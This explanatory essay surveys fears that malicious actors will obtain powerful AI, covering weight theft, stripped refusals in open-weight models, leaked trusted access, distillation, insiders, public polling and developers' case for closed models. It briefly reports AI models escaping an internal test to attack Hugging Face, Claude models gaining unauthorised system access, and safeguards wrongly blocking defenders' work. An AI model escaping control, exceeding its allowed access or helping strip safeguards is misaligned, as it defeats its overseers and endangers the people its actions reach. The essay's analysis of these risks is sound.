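# The fear that malicious people will get hold of powerful AI

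## What people fear, and the ways a malicious actor could obtain AI

A common fear about artificial intelligence (AI) is that people, groups or states will use it to harm others on purpose. They are usually called malicious actors, or bad actors, and might be criminals, terrorists, hostile governments, or AI company employees who have turned against their employer.

In the clearest case, someone steals a copy of a leading AI model from the company that built it and runs it on other computers. The company can see what its own customers ask for, block some requests and close accounts, but it can do none of this with the stolen copy and may not know that the copy exists.

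On 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, a Silicon Valley congressman and the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI about the danger of AI theft and asked what attempts they knew of. Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story that appeared in French, reports Khanna's warning that a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity if it stole an advanced model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). Khanna also wrote that if China stole them, America's lead in AI could vanish with one click.

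The fear about China is largely about who is ahead, while the fear about humanity is about what a thief would do with the stolen model. The second fear comes true only if the group gets the weights out, has the computers to run them, and gains from the model some power to do harm that it could not get elsewhere.

### Weights, closed models and open ones

A model like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude is a network of simple processing units, and the strengths of the connections between them are called weights. During training, software feeds the model billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The main stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips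 for weeks or months.

Training an AI model produces a set of files containing its weights, and these files are easy to copy. That is why RAND, an American research organisation, called the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI developer. The concern is greatest for frontier models, which RAND defines as those that match or exceed the most advanced models at the time of their development.

Most of the best models are closed, which means the developer keeps the weights on computers it controls. Customers type into a website or app, or write a program that sends requests over the internet. The model runs on those computers, and the customer receives only the answer. Some developers also let customers adapt a model to their own needs without giving them the weights.

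The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, run and alter them. Meta's Llama models and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 are examples. Open-weight is not quite the same as open source, since most of these developers keep their training code and data private. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a closed model to a helper whose company controls how people deal with it, and an open-weight model to a helper that "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with."

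### What safeguards do, and why they depend on who holds the weights

Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Developers train the model itself to refuse. They also use separate programs called classifiers to screen requests and answers and block or flag the dangerous ones, and their staff look for misuse and ban accounts. When Anthropic found that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, it banned and reported the accounts. CBS News pointed out that Anthropic could find them partly because Claude is a closed model.

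Someone who holds the weights can get around both kinds of safeguard. The classifiers and account bans are part of the company's service, so they don't come with a copy of the model. The trained refusals do, but the holder can remove them by changing the weights. Cappos calls the safeguards of an open-weight model "effectively meaningless". Bengio and colleagues agree that these safeguards are far easier to remove than those of a closed model, but they expect many users to lack the skill or motive to do so, and they worry about a highly motivated few.

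That is only partly reassuring, because one skilled person can do the work and share the result. CBS News found more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, under a search term for models stripped of their refusals, though we can't tell from that count how many are any good. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a protection that survives copying better, because the model has less to give away even after someone removes its refusals. Bengio and colleagues note that the model may also lose some useful abilities this way.

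A developer cannot take back a model's weights after releasing them. Hugging Face can delete a model from its site, which will stop many casual users, but the copies people have already saved will still work.

### Who the malicious actors are

The actors differ in what they want as well as what they can do. Petty criminals and organised gangs mostly want money. Terrorists want to kill or frighten people. States want intelligence, military advantage or a stronger AI industry, and a company may want a rival's technology without paying to develop it. Insiders, meaning employees or contractors who abuse legitimate access, may act for any of these reasons or out of a private grievance.

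Malicious actors' means vary widely. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* describes a study of weight theft that the security firm wrote with RAND. The study covers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations, and it uses five security levels to grade a developer's defences against them.

States are probably better able to steal model weights from a frontier developer than the non-state groups that might want mass death, and most states have reasons not to endanger everyone, themselves included. The worst case Khanna warns of would therefore require an unusually capable group, a careless or reckless state that lets the weights spread further, or an easier way to obtain the AI than theft.

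### Six ways to obtain powerful AI

The simplest way to obtain AI is to sign up as an ordinary customer. Almost anyone can do this, from a lone fraudster to government hackers using false names. They can use the model only under the company's supervision. The company keeps the model itself, leaves the safeguards on, and can close their accounts. Developers have made the safeguards harder to get around, but Bengio and colleagues report that people who try still succeed at a high rate.

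Under an arrangement called trusted access, developers give a model's most dangerous abilities only to users they have vetted. A malicious actor would then have to get in by deceit or with someone else's credentials. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as better than its earlier models at finding security flaws in software, to 40 companies. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account that a handful of people in a private chat group reached the model on the day it was announced. One of them worked as a contractor for Anthropic, and the group used information about Anthropic's past practices, leaked in an earlier breach at another firm, to guess where the model was.

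Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The group reportedly did not use Mythos for cyberattacks. Both accounts describe people using the model and give no sign that they copied its weights, so Anthropic could in principle cut off their access. But they still had access when Bloomberg published, and a company can only supervise users it has noticed. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access. He added that China must have got in already, but this is a guess, since a contractor's friends getting in is weak evidence that a foreign intelligence service did too.

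Someone who steals a model's weights can run it with no company watching, alter it, and pass it on. As of December 2025 Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case, and Alper wrote the following autumn that few were known. Such a theft would probably take a state, or someone with inside help. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* summarises a December 2026 *Financial Times* report that the two companies' defences can deter cybercriminals but may not stop a sophisticated state operation. (Reuters could not verify that report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.) The thief would also need enough computing power to run the model, which is easy for a government to get but harder for a gang.

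Someone who steals an AI model may gain abilities that no customer can buy. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* on 2 December that AI companies had told the US government of discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. Days earlier, Anthropic had announced a new theoretical attack on mathematical problems that encryption relies on. It had used unreleased Claude models to find the attack, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. Anthropic said that nobody could yet turn the method into a practical attack, and officials saw no immediate and widespread threat. But someone who stole such a model could use it to look for similar attacks in secret.

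Distillation copies a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. The copier sends a "teacher" model many questions and trains a "student" model on the answers. Developers legitimately do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Copying a leading company's model without permission breaks the company's terms of use, as The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* explains. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing so through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). The copier fully controls the student model, but it is an imitation, and making a good one takes a capable starting model, computing power and skilled staff, which AI companies and states can obtain but nearly all criminals cannot.

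Criminals have less need to steal a model, because they can download an open-weight one. This is legal, usually costs nothing, and gives them the same full control as theft would. Anyone who owns or rents suitable computers can run one. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. The great majority of users are harmless. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), for example, describes Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding firm Anysphere using Chinese models for customer assistance, programming and stocktaking.

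Distilled models can also be released for anyone to download. The House Homeland Security Committee (November 2026), in a joint report with the select committee on China, found that Chinese open-weight models had reached near-frontier performance, and that much of their apparent progress depended on abilities extracted from American models. If that is right, criminals who lack the means to distill a model themselves can still get those abilities by downloading one.

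Finally, some people already have access, and what they could obtain depends on their job. A contractor may only be able to use a model, while an engineer who works with the weights might copy them or run the model without the filters that customers face. Outsiders can recruit or plant such people. In April, Senator Banks's office (2026) announced letters asking AI companies how they manage insider threats and pointing to corporate infiltration and coercion by the Chinese Communist Party. An owner or chief executive has full control from the start, and a government that took over a developer would too, so security against theft does not protect against either.

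### Misuse and misalignment

Everything so far concerns misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm. Misalignment is a different problem, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues also separate the two, listing malicious use under one heading and malfunctions, including loss of control, under another.

An incident in July 2026 shows the difference. Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that, days later, OpenAI revealed that its own AI models had carried out the attack after escaping an internal test. No thief or malicious customer was involved, and even the strictest vetting of users would not have prevented it. To the victim, an attack by escaped AI models can look like one by a malicious person, at least at first.

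A stolen model might also be misaligned, in which case neither its developer nor whoever was running it would control it.

### Where opinions part

People who accept all of the above still disagree about how worried to be, and most of the disagreement comes down to four questions.

The danger depends on who, if anyone, could steal a frontier model. If only a handful of states could, the danger is mainly espionage and rivalry between governments. Khanna's warning about humanity looks much more plausible if a gang or one bribed engineer could do it.

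A company trying to keep malicious customers out has to judge strangers by their accounts and requests, and a defender's request can look just like an attacker's. CBS News reports that while Hugging Face was investigating the July attack, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked its work because they misclassified it as an attempted exploit. Tighter screening would catch more criminals but also turn away more defenders.

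Uplift is the extra harm that a malicious actor can do with AI, beyond what they could do by other means. If uplift is small, none of the six routes matters very much. Lindner thinks that AI already makes cyberattacks much easier for people with some technical background, but he was unsure how much of Mythos's supposed danger was real. Sam Altman, the head of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing".

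If open-weight models trail closed ones by less than a year, withholding a closed model delays malicious actors by months, unless the gap widens. That delay can be useful. Mozilla used a preview of Mythos to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, so an attacker who gets a comparable model later won't be able to exploit them. The delay is much less useful against a danger that nobody can fix in the meantime.

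## How common the fear is among the public

Most Americans worry that people will use AI to harm others, but other worries about AI, such as job losses and misinformation, usually rank higher. When people describe in their own words how others might misuse AI, they mostly talk about scams, hacking and propaganda. Pollsters have rarely asked about stolen models.

General unease about AI is easier to measure, but it is weak evidence of how common this fear is. In October 2026 an AP-NORC poll found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Someone might give that answer because they worry about criminals using AI, but they might equally be worried about their job or their children's homework.

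### How misuse ranks among other worries

In November and December 2025, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic (2026). Respondents marked which of 20 possible harms from AI concerned them personally and rated how worried they were on a five-point scale. 64% were at least "somewhat worried" about job loss, 56% about people relying on AI until they can't think for themselves, and 52% about misinformation.

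Criminal use and surveillance were also among the most common worries. More people worried about criminal use, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue". Only three of the 20 harms worried a majority of Americans, and all 20 worried at least a quarter, so each of these four must have worried between 25% and 50%. These percentages include both people who are mildly uneasy and people who are very afraid.

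Hacking came first in a later Ipsos poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post*. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, published by The Pulse of NH in October 2026, reports that 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. The figure was 65% for the loss of many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions, 54% for growing inequality and 33% for human extinction.

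This may not reflect a jump in the fear of hackers, because "AI hacking" could mean a criminal using an AI model or a model breaking in by itself, and OpenAI's escaped models had attacked Hugging Face only three months earlier. In addition, the poll asked how big each risk was, and people can rate a risk as high without worrying much about it themselves.

A list of harms can also suggest concerns that people wouldn't have raised themselves. For *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), the polling firm Civiqs instead asked Americans to describe in their own words how AI is unsafe. It collected 4,565 answers as part of a survey that ran from April to August 2025. Its staff used AI to help sort the answers into 11 groups, placing each person under the concern they expressed most strongly. Misinformation and mistakes came first with 21%, followed by malicious use by bad actors with 14%.

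Civiqs put deepfakes, impersonation and identity fraud in a separate group, with 8%. These are mostly deliberate too, and adding the two groups gives 22%, about level with misinformation. The sum is rough, because some people in the deepfake group simply disliked not knowing whether a picture was real, and some in the misinformation group may have been thinking of deliberate lies. Civiqs also left out people who saw no danger or were unsure, so these are shares of people who named a concern, not of all Americans.

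One respondent who feared misuse wrote that AI can "be used to deceive people and scam them", and another listed "fraud, propaganda, and harassment". Civiqs describes the malicious-use group as worried about scammers, hackers and thieves, and about governments and political groups that spread propaganda. Its description doesn't mention biological weapons or stolen models. The respondents answered before Anthropic announced Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face took place, so cyberattacks might come up more often today.

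### Evidence from other countries

Evidence from outside the United States is thinner. In one week of December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview about their hopes and fears for AI, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. A version of Claude conducted the interviews, and other Claude-based programs sorted the answers. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 13.0% raised malicious use, making it the eighth most common of 13 concerns. The most common was unreliable answers, at 26.7%, followed by jobs and the economy, at 22.3%.

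The malicious use category included scams, fraud, hacking, bioweapons and even autonomous military weapons, so we can't tell from the 13% how many people were thinking of terrorism and how many of phishing emails. Surveillance and privacy formed a separate category, with 13.1%. In Western Europe 17% of participants raised it, compared with only 7% in East Asia.

The interviews probably understate how common the fear is in the wider population. All participants already used Claude, and in Anthropic's American survey the heaviest AI users were less worried than the general public about every harm listed. The interviewer also asked participants whether AI could develop in ways contrary to their own vision or values, which is more likely to prompt complaints about the product or AI's effect on their own lives than thoughts about criminals.

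About 23,000 of the participants were in North America, and most were elsewhere. But they were customers of one company who volunteered, so we can't use their answers to estimate what share of Germans or Indians fear misuse.

### Why the percentages differ so much

How many people report a concern depends heavily on how they are asked, which is why the figures for job loss vary so much. In Anthropic's survey, where people could mark as many of 20 harms as they liked, 64% were worried about job loss. In its interviews, people had to think of their concerns themselves and raised 2.3 each on average, and only 22% raised jobs and the economy. Civiqs counted just one main concern per person, and only 9% of the people it asked had jobs or the economy as theirs.

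People who share a worry when they see it on a list may not think of it when asked an open question. Many more people could therefore be worried about malicious use than the 14% in Civiqs' results.

Limiting people to their top three answers also changes the figures. Anthropic let people pick only three hopes from a list of 17, and curing diseases came first with 48%. It warns readers not to compare these numbers with the ones for fears. If it had limited people to three fears as well, the figure for criminal use would almost certainly have been lower, because many people who worry about crime worry more about their jobs.

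### People using AI, or AI acting on its own

Some recent polls compare the fear of misuse with the fear of AI itself. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so, while 12% gave no opinion. The poll followed a summer of news about AI models escaping their developers' control, which one might have expected to make people more concerned about the agents.

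YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults for CBS News from 16 to 18 September and found the same ranking of fears. Most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and even more worry that people will use the models to harm others (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

If most people hold each worry, many must hold both. Quinnipiac also found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Its 52% to 33% result shows which danger concerns people more, but people outside the 33% also fear AI acting alone.

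Anthropic also found more fear of malicious use than of AI becoming uncontrollable, in both its survey and its interviews. Only 6.7% of interviewees raised existential risk, a category that includes loss of control. Anthropic commissioned both studies, chose the questions, and links the survey's results to its own policy proposals, so the finding is more credible because other pollsters reached it too. In Civiqs's poll, 14% mainly feared malicious use, compared with 8% who mainly feared AI becoming autonomous.

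One survey, by contrast, appears to show more concern about losing control of AI than about its misuse. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), which polled 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June, 84% agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI systems and that Congress should address it, while 71% supported a bill that would require safety tests before release, including tests of whether bad actors could weaponise the most powerful systems. But the institute gave people arguments for and against the bill and only asked them to agree or disagree with the statement about losing control, and people tend to agree with a statement when they aren't given the other side.

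The comparison between people and AI also covers more than the fear of malicious outsiders, since the "humans" who use AI to harm humanity could be one's own government or the head of an AI company, as well as terrorists or fraudsters. The same Quinnipiac poll found very low trust in AI companies' leaders, so some of the 52% may have been thinking of them.

### Attacks by foreign governments

The highest figures come from questions about foreign governments. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reports a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national security organisation. Nearly nine in ten American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States in the next 20 years, and 43% thought it very likely.

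Someone who agrees that a foreign government will use AI in some attack by 2045 may be making a safe prediction rather than expressing fear, because twenty years is a long time and "attack" could mean anything from a stolen password to a war.

Morning Consult had asked 2,076 registered voters a similar question earlier that year, from 13 to 15 February (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *National Tracking Poll*, 2025). It told them that foreign adversaries could use AI to harm the country through cyberattacks, attacks on critical infrastructure, espionage and surveillance, then asked how likely they thought it was that foreign actors would use AI to harm the United States. Again 43% answered "very likely", and 33% answered "somewhat likely". Excluding the 12% who had no opinion, 87% thought it likely, which is close to Gallup's result.

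The poll listed four kinds of attack just before asking whether attacks were likely, which probably raised the number who said yes. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group, commissioned the poll. Its press release, MacKenzie's *Poll*, opened with the combined figure of 76% and did not repeat the list of attacks. Gallup's similar result suggests that the wording didn't create the belief, but the wording may have made the belief look firmer than it is.

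In the same poll, voters could choose any number of AI issues that they wanted the Trump administration to address. National security came first with 63%, ahead of misinformation (57%) and job loss (46%), whereas job loss led in Anthropic's survey. But the voters had already answered seven questions, nearly all about China or national security. They were also choosing tasks for a government, which almost everyone expects to defend the country.

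CBS News' *New poll shows Americans are worried about AI harm before midterms* (September 2026) similarly reports that a large portion of Americans believe other countries could use AI models to harm humans.

### Whether people fear the theft of models

The nearest thing to a direct question about theft comes from a June 2024 survey of 1,040 Americans by the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates a more cautious approach to AI. TIME reported that voters were worried about China stealing the most powerful models from American companies, but gave no percentage.

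In January 2025, the AI Policy Institute told 1,228 people that some policymakers were proposing mandatory cybersecurity standards for developers of advanced AI, "to protect this technology from theft by foreign adversaries". *AIPI Toplines* (2025) reports that 68% supported the idea, 9% opposed it and 23% were unsure. Democrats and Republicans hardly differed. When the next question added the objection that such rules are a burden and deter innovation, 64% still sided with the supporters.

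In the institute's June 2026 survey, which worded the idea differently, 70% of likely voters supported requiring strong cybersecurity at AI companies to stop foreign governments from obtaining their technology, and 14% opposed it.

These large majorities persist when people hear a counterargument, but the questions measure approval of a precaution, which is different from fear. Most people, including those who never worry about bank robbers, would agree that a bank should lock its vault. The questions also mention the threat and the remedy together, so someone who had never thought about model theft could easily support the rule.

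A change of wording can also look like a change of opinion. In a January 2025 poll by the AI Policy Institute, 52% said that keeping powerful AI models out of the hands of America's enemies mattered more to them than giving developers the freedom to innovate. In June 2026 the figure was 71%. But by then the institute had added "maintaining America's strategic advantage" to the option, so people who mainly wanted to stay ahead of China could choose it too. It had also switched to surveying likely voters. The institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* reports that in another poll, from 18 June 2026, about two-thirds chose to keep powerful AI from adversaries.

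Older voters are much more likely than younger ones to put keeping AI from America's enemies first. In the survey of 10 and 11 June, 87% of those aged 65 and over did so, compared with 54% of those under 35.

All these questions are about foreign governments stealing models. The institute did not ask about theft by gangs, terrorist groups or employees. A January 2025 question about exports did include the argument that terrorists could use powerful American models for cyber and biological attacks. After reading arguments on both sides, 63% wanted to make it illegal to export such models to potential adversaries.

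Most surveys ask what harm someone might do with AI, not how they would get it, so these results don't mean that people are relaxed about theft. A person who fears terrorists armed with AI may never have wondered whether the terrorists would steal a model, download one or open an account under a false name. The polls support only the narrower claim that when people bring up misuse unprompted, they talk about crimes that could happen to them and rarely mention how the criminal got the AI.

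### Trust in the companies that guard AI

People who fear misuse do not necessarily trust AI companies to prevent it. In Anthropic's survey, 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. This was the lowest share for any institution listed, below state and local government (19%), the federal government (20%) and international bodies (20%). Independent experts were the most trusted, at 43%.

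Quinnipiac's figures are similar, though slightly better for the industry. It found that 24% of Americans had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies, though only 3% had a lot. Another 29% had not so much trust, and 45% had none. People may be more willing to express "some" trust in a company's leaders than to say they would let the company decide how a technology develops, which could explain the gap between 24% and 15%.

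Civiqs found that 19% of Americans trusted AI to be safe and 65% did not. These answers, too, cover more than fear of misuse, since someone may distrust AI because it makes mistakes.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in the results of its survey, but the 15% it published is unflattering for an AI company. Its choice of questions is a bigger concern than any temptation to hide bad results. People could rate only the 20 harms Anthropic listed, and a different list might have produced a different ranking.

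The distrust also shows in public support for government rules on AI. In a June 2026 AI Policy Institute poll, 62% of likely voters preferred that the federal government set safety standards for AI, while 24% preferred that the companies do it. Gallup found that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development.

Yet people don't trust the government much either. In Anthropic's survey, 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, but less than a third as many trusted the federal government to make decisions about it. Many seem to want someone outside both industry and politics to check the companies' work. That would fit with the relatively high trust in independent experts, and with Quinnipiac's finding that 86% would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if it slowed them down.

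## The developers' case for restricting the most capable models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their best models closed, and Anthropic and OpenAI also withhold some dangerous abilities from most paying customers. They argue that a very small number of people would use those abilities to cause a disaster, and that a developer can stop them only while it controls the model.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the fullest version of this argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which has two chapters on misuse. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

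### Motive and ability

Amodei starts from the idea that mass killing takes both motive and ability, which he credits to an essay the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote 25 years earlier. A disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting, but probably can't build a nuclear weapon or release a plague.

The people who could release a plague seldom want to. Someone with that ability probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. Amodei thinks ability and motive may even be negatively correlated, because the patience and stability needed to become an expert are uncommon among people who want to murder strangers.

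There are exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, who worked in biodefence, seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. But none of them used a contagious disease in these attacks, and Amodei believes this is because even they couldn't make or obtain one.

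AI could give malicious people abilities they now lack. Amodei is less worried that a model will reveal a secret fact than that it will guide an average person through a difficult process that might take weeks or months. He compares this to technical support, with the person describing each problem and the model working out what went wrong. A malicious loner would then have a virologist's abilities without the years of training and work that normally keep such people from acquiring them.

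He worries most about biology because a disease spreads by itself, while health services have to detect it and then organise vaccines and treatment for huge numbers of people. Cyberattacks worry him less, since they are much less likely to kill anyone and defenders have some hope of keeping up.

### The objections Amodei answers

Amodei says that certain key steps and the practical know-how for biological weapons were never on Google, and that by the end of 2023 models were adding to what a search could provide. He is replying to sceptics who told Anthropic that year that everything a model could explain about these weapons was already on Google.

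The sceptics then objected that theoretical knowledge isn't enough to make a weapon. Amodei answers with Anthropic's own measurements from mid-2025, which suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Anthropic therefore released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. The measurements are weaker evidence than they seem, because a tiny chance of success is still tiny after doubling, and someone who succeeds at part of the work may still be unable to finish a weapon.

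Others would rather stop attackers at a later stage, for example by making companies that sell custom DNA check their orders for dangerous sequences. Amodei supports this too, but says American law doesn't require it. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu.

The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that few violent people may want to use biological weapons, even if AI makes them easy to obtain. An attacker might catch the disease, which is also hard to aim at particular victims and doesn't suit fantasies of military-style combat. Many disturbed people would also give up on a project that takes months. Amodei accepts all this but calls it "flimsy protection", because terrorists can be very patient, as the planning of the September 11 attacks showed, and one attacker would be enough.

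This part of the argument has the least evidence behind it. Amodei admits he is relying on a judgement about what very unusual people will do. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as it becomes widely possible, but he worries that, over several years and millions of people, somebody will try.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers can illustrate Amodei's reasoning, which he doesn't quantify. Suppose 1.2 billion people use an AI model, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of attempting a catastrophe with it. On average, there would be 1.2 attempts. The chance that nobody tries is (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^1,200,000,000, or about 30%, so the chance of at least one attempt is about 70%.

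That result depends mostly on the one-in-a-billion rate, which nobody has measured. If the true rate were one in ten billion, the chance of an attempt would be 11%, and if it were one in a hundred million, an attempt would be almost certain. The result also depends on whether the rate is per year or per lifetime. If it is yearly and the number of users stays the same, the chance over five years is more than 99%.

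The calculation also assumes that people decide independently, whereas real attackers join groups and copy each other. If attackers always came in groups of twelve, the average number of groups would be 0.1, and the chance of at least one attempt would drop to about 10%. However, each attempt would involve more people, and copycats could raise the rate of attempts.

Finally, attempts can fail. If one attempt in a hundred succeeded, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 1.2% rather than 70%. People could attempt catastrophes before AI existed, so the developers' claims about AI mainly concern this success rate. If AI doubled it, the chance of a catastrophe would rise to about 2.4%. For a catastrophe that killed a million people, that increase would amount to roughly 12,000 extra deaths on average.

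The same arithmetic shows why developers like to limit access. If only 10,000 people could use the dangerous abilities, and they were no more malicious than anyone else, the chance of an attempt would fall from 70% to one in 100,000. In practice the chance wouldn't fall that far, because malicious people would try especially hard to get access, and those who failed might use another model.

### From safeguards to closed models

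This argument for safeguards is also an argument for closed models, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards, and a developer can't recall weights it has published.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out when a model's abilities call for extra protection. A model reaches the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it could help people with low or medium resources cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Other thresholds cover cyberattacks and the manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour. Once a model reaches a threshold, Google wants the model's weights protected.

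Google also points out that the people who would gain most from help with such weapons are unlikely to be very capable thieves. Their access to powerful models therefore probably depends more on what a developer chooses to publish or sell than on how well it guards its computers.

OpenAI faced the decision with Astra, which it classed as its first model with "Critical" cybersecurity abilities in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026). With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. In one test by experts, it found a way to take control of a computer when the user's browser opened a file. Very few people can do this, so here too AI would give scarce skills to anyone with access to it.

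OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests. In its tests with prompts designed to get around safeguards, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account monitoring would still have to catch the rest, about one in twelve. OpenAI therefore planned to give the public a cautious version and open Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers first, then to more defenders. It accepted that the safeguards would sometimes block legitimate work, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) includes the same warning.

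A limited release also gives defenders a head start, as it did when Mozilla patched Firefox. Anthropic (2026) cites this as its reason for restricting Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser.

Together, these steps make a reasonable case. A developer only has to believe that a few of its customers might be dangerous, that the harm could be huge, and that it can't take the weights back once it publishes them.

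But Google also concedes that its recommended security levels will be of limited use to society unless the whole industry adopts them. If a similar model with weaker safeguards is already public, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little danger. It also allows for publishing a model's weights when it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. The case for restricting a model is therefore strongest while that model is clearly ahead of all the others.

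### Earlier warnings

The argument predates today's chatbots. In February 2018, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 co-authors published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They expected AI to make existing kinds of attack cheaper and open to more people, and to make new kinds possible. Among other things, they suggested that researchers assess the risks of some work before publishing it, and look into offering certain systems only through a central service. Two of the co-authors, Amodei and Jack Clark, worked at OpenAI then and later helped found Anthropic.

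OpenAI put some of this into practice in February 2019. It announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, but published only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others and write spam. Some researchers accused it of exaggerating the danger to get attention.

OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. Also in August, two recent graduates announced that they had reproduced the full model with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI published the full model in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

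The feared flood of fake news did not follow GPT-2's release, and people who doubt today's warnings often cite this. But GPT-2 was far weaker than Astra or Mythos, so its harmlessness is little evidence of theirs. The graduates' success in reproducing GPT-2 is more relevant, because it shows how soon others can catch up with a model that a company is holding back. Today, reproducing a frontier model costs vastly more than $50,000, which makes restriction more useful than it was in 2019.

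When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights private and sold access to the model. It said this made it easier to respond to misuse, since it could change or withdraw access later, and that the income would help pay for its research. It did not publish the weights of another language model until August 2025. So since 2020, the policy OpenAI considers safer has also been the one that earns it money. The same is true of Anthropic. This is a reason to check the safety argument carefully, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

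### "The wrong hands"

Developers also make their case to the general public, in simpler language. Anthropic's *Inviting hard questions*, published on 9 July 2026, lists worries about AI, such as job loss and the loss of human agency, and adds that many people are concerned about what happens if AI's capabilities "fall into the wrong hands". Of the measures Anthropic then describes, the one that addresses this worry is its investment in safeguards to reduce the risk of misuse.

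The text is part of an advertising campaign. Creative Salon's *Anthropic takes on AI's hardest questions* reprints it with credits for the agency Mother, a media buyer and a film director. In *Anthropic Asks Some Hard Questions* (2026), STALKR, which worked on the images, describes a 90-second film that aired extensively during the football World Cup.

The ordinary phrase "fall into the wrong hands" matches what many people told pollsters they were afraid of, but it also suggests that the capabilities are in the right hands now. It makes powerful AI sound like a dangerous chemical in a locked cupboard, where the only question is who else might get the key. The phrase leaves out the people who build the AI, sell it and decide how powerful to make it. If outsiders are the danger, the company's role is to keep them out, and better safeguards are the obvious solution.

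This leaves out dangers that start inside the company. On 30 July, three weeks after the text appeared, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models, none of them stolen, had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The phrase also draws attention away from the possibility that a company's own leaders, or a government that controls it, might misuse its AI.

Anthropic openly acknowledges these other dangers. In the same text, it mentions research on aligning its models, and the first question it quotes from the public is who decides the rules for AI. In his essay, Amodei worries more about governments and other established powers using AI to seize control than about lone killers. He also wants close scrutiny of AI companies because he doubts that ordinary corporate governance is adequate. OpenAI, too, says Astra could cause severe harm either through malicious use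 or by taking unauthorised actions by itself.

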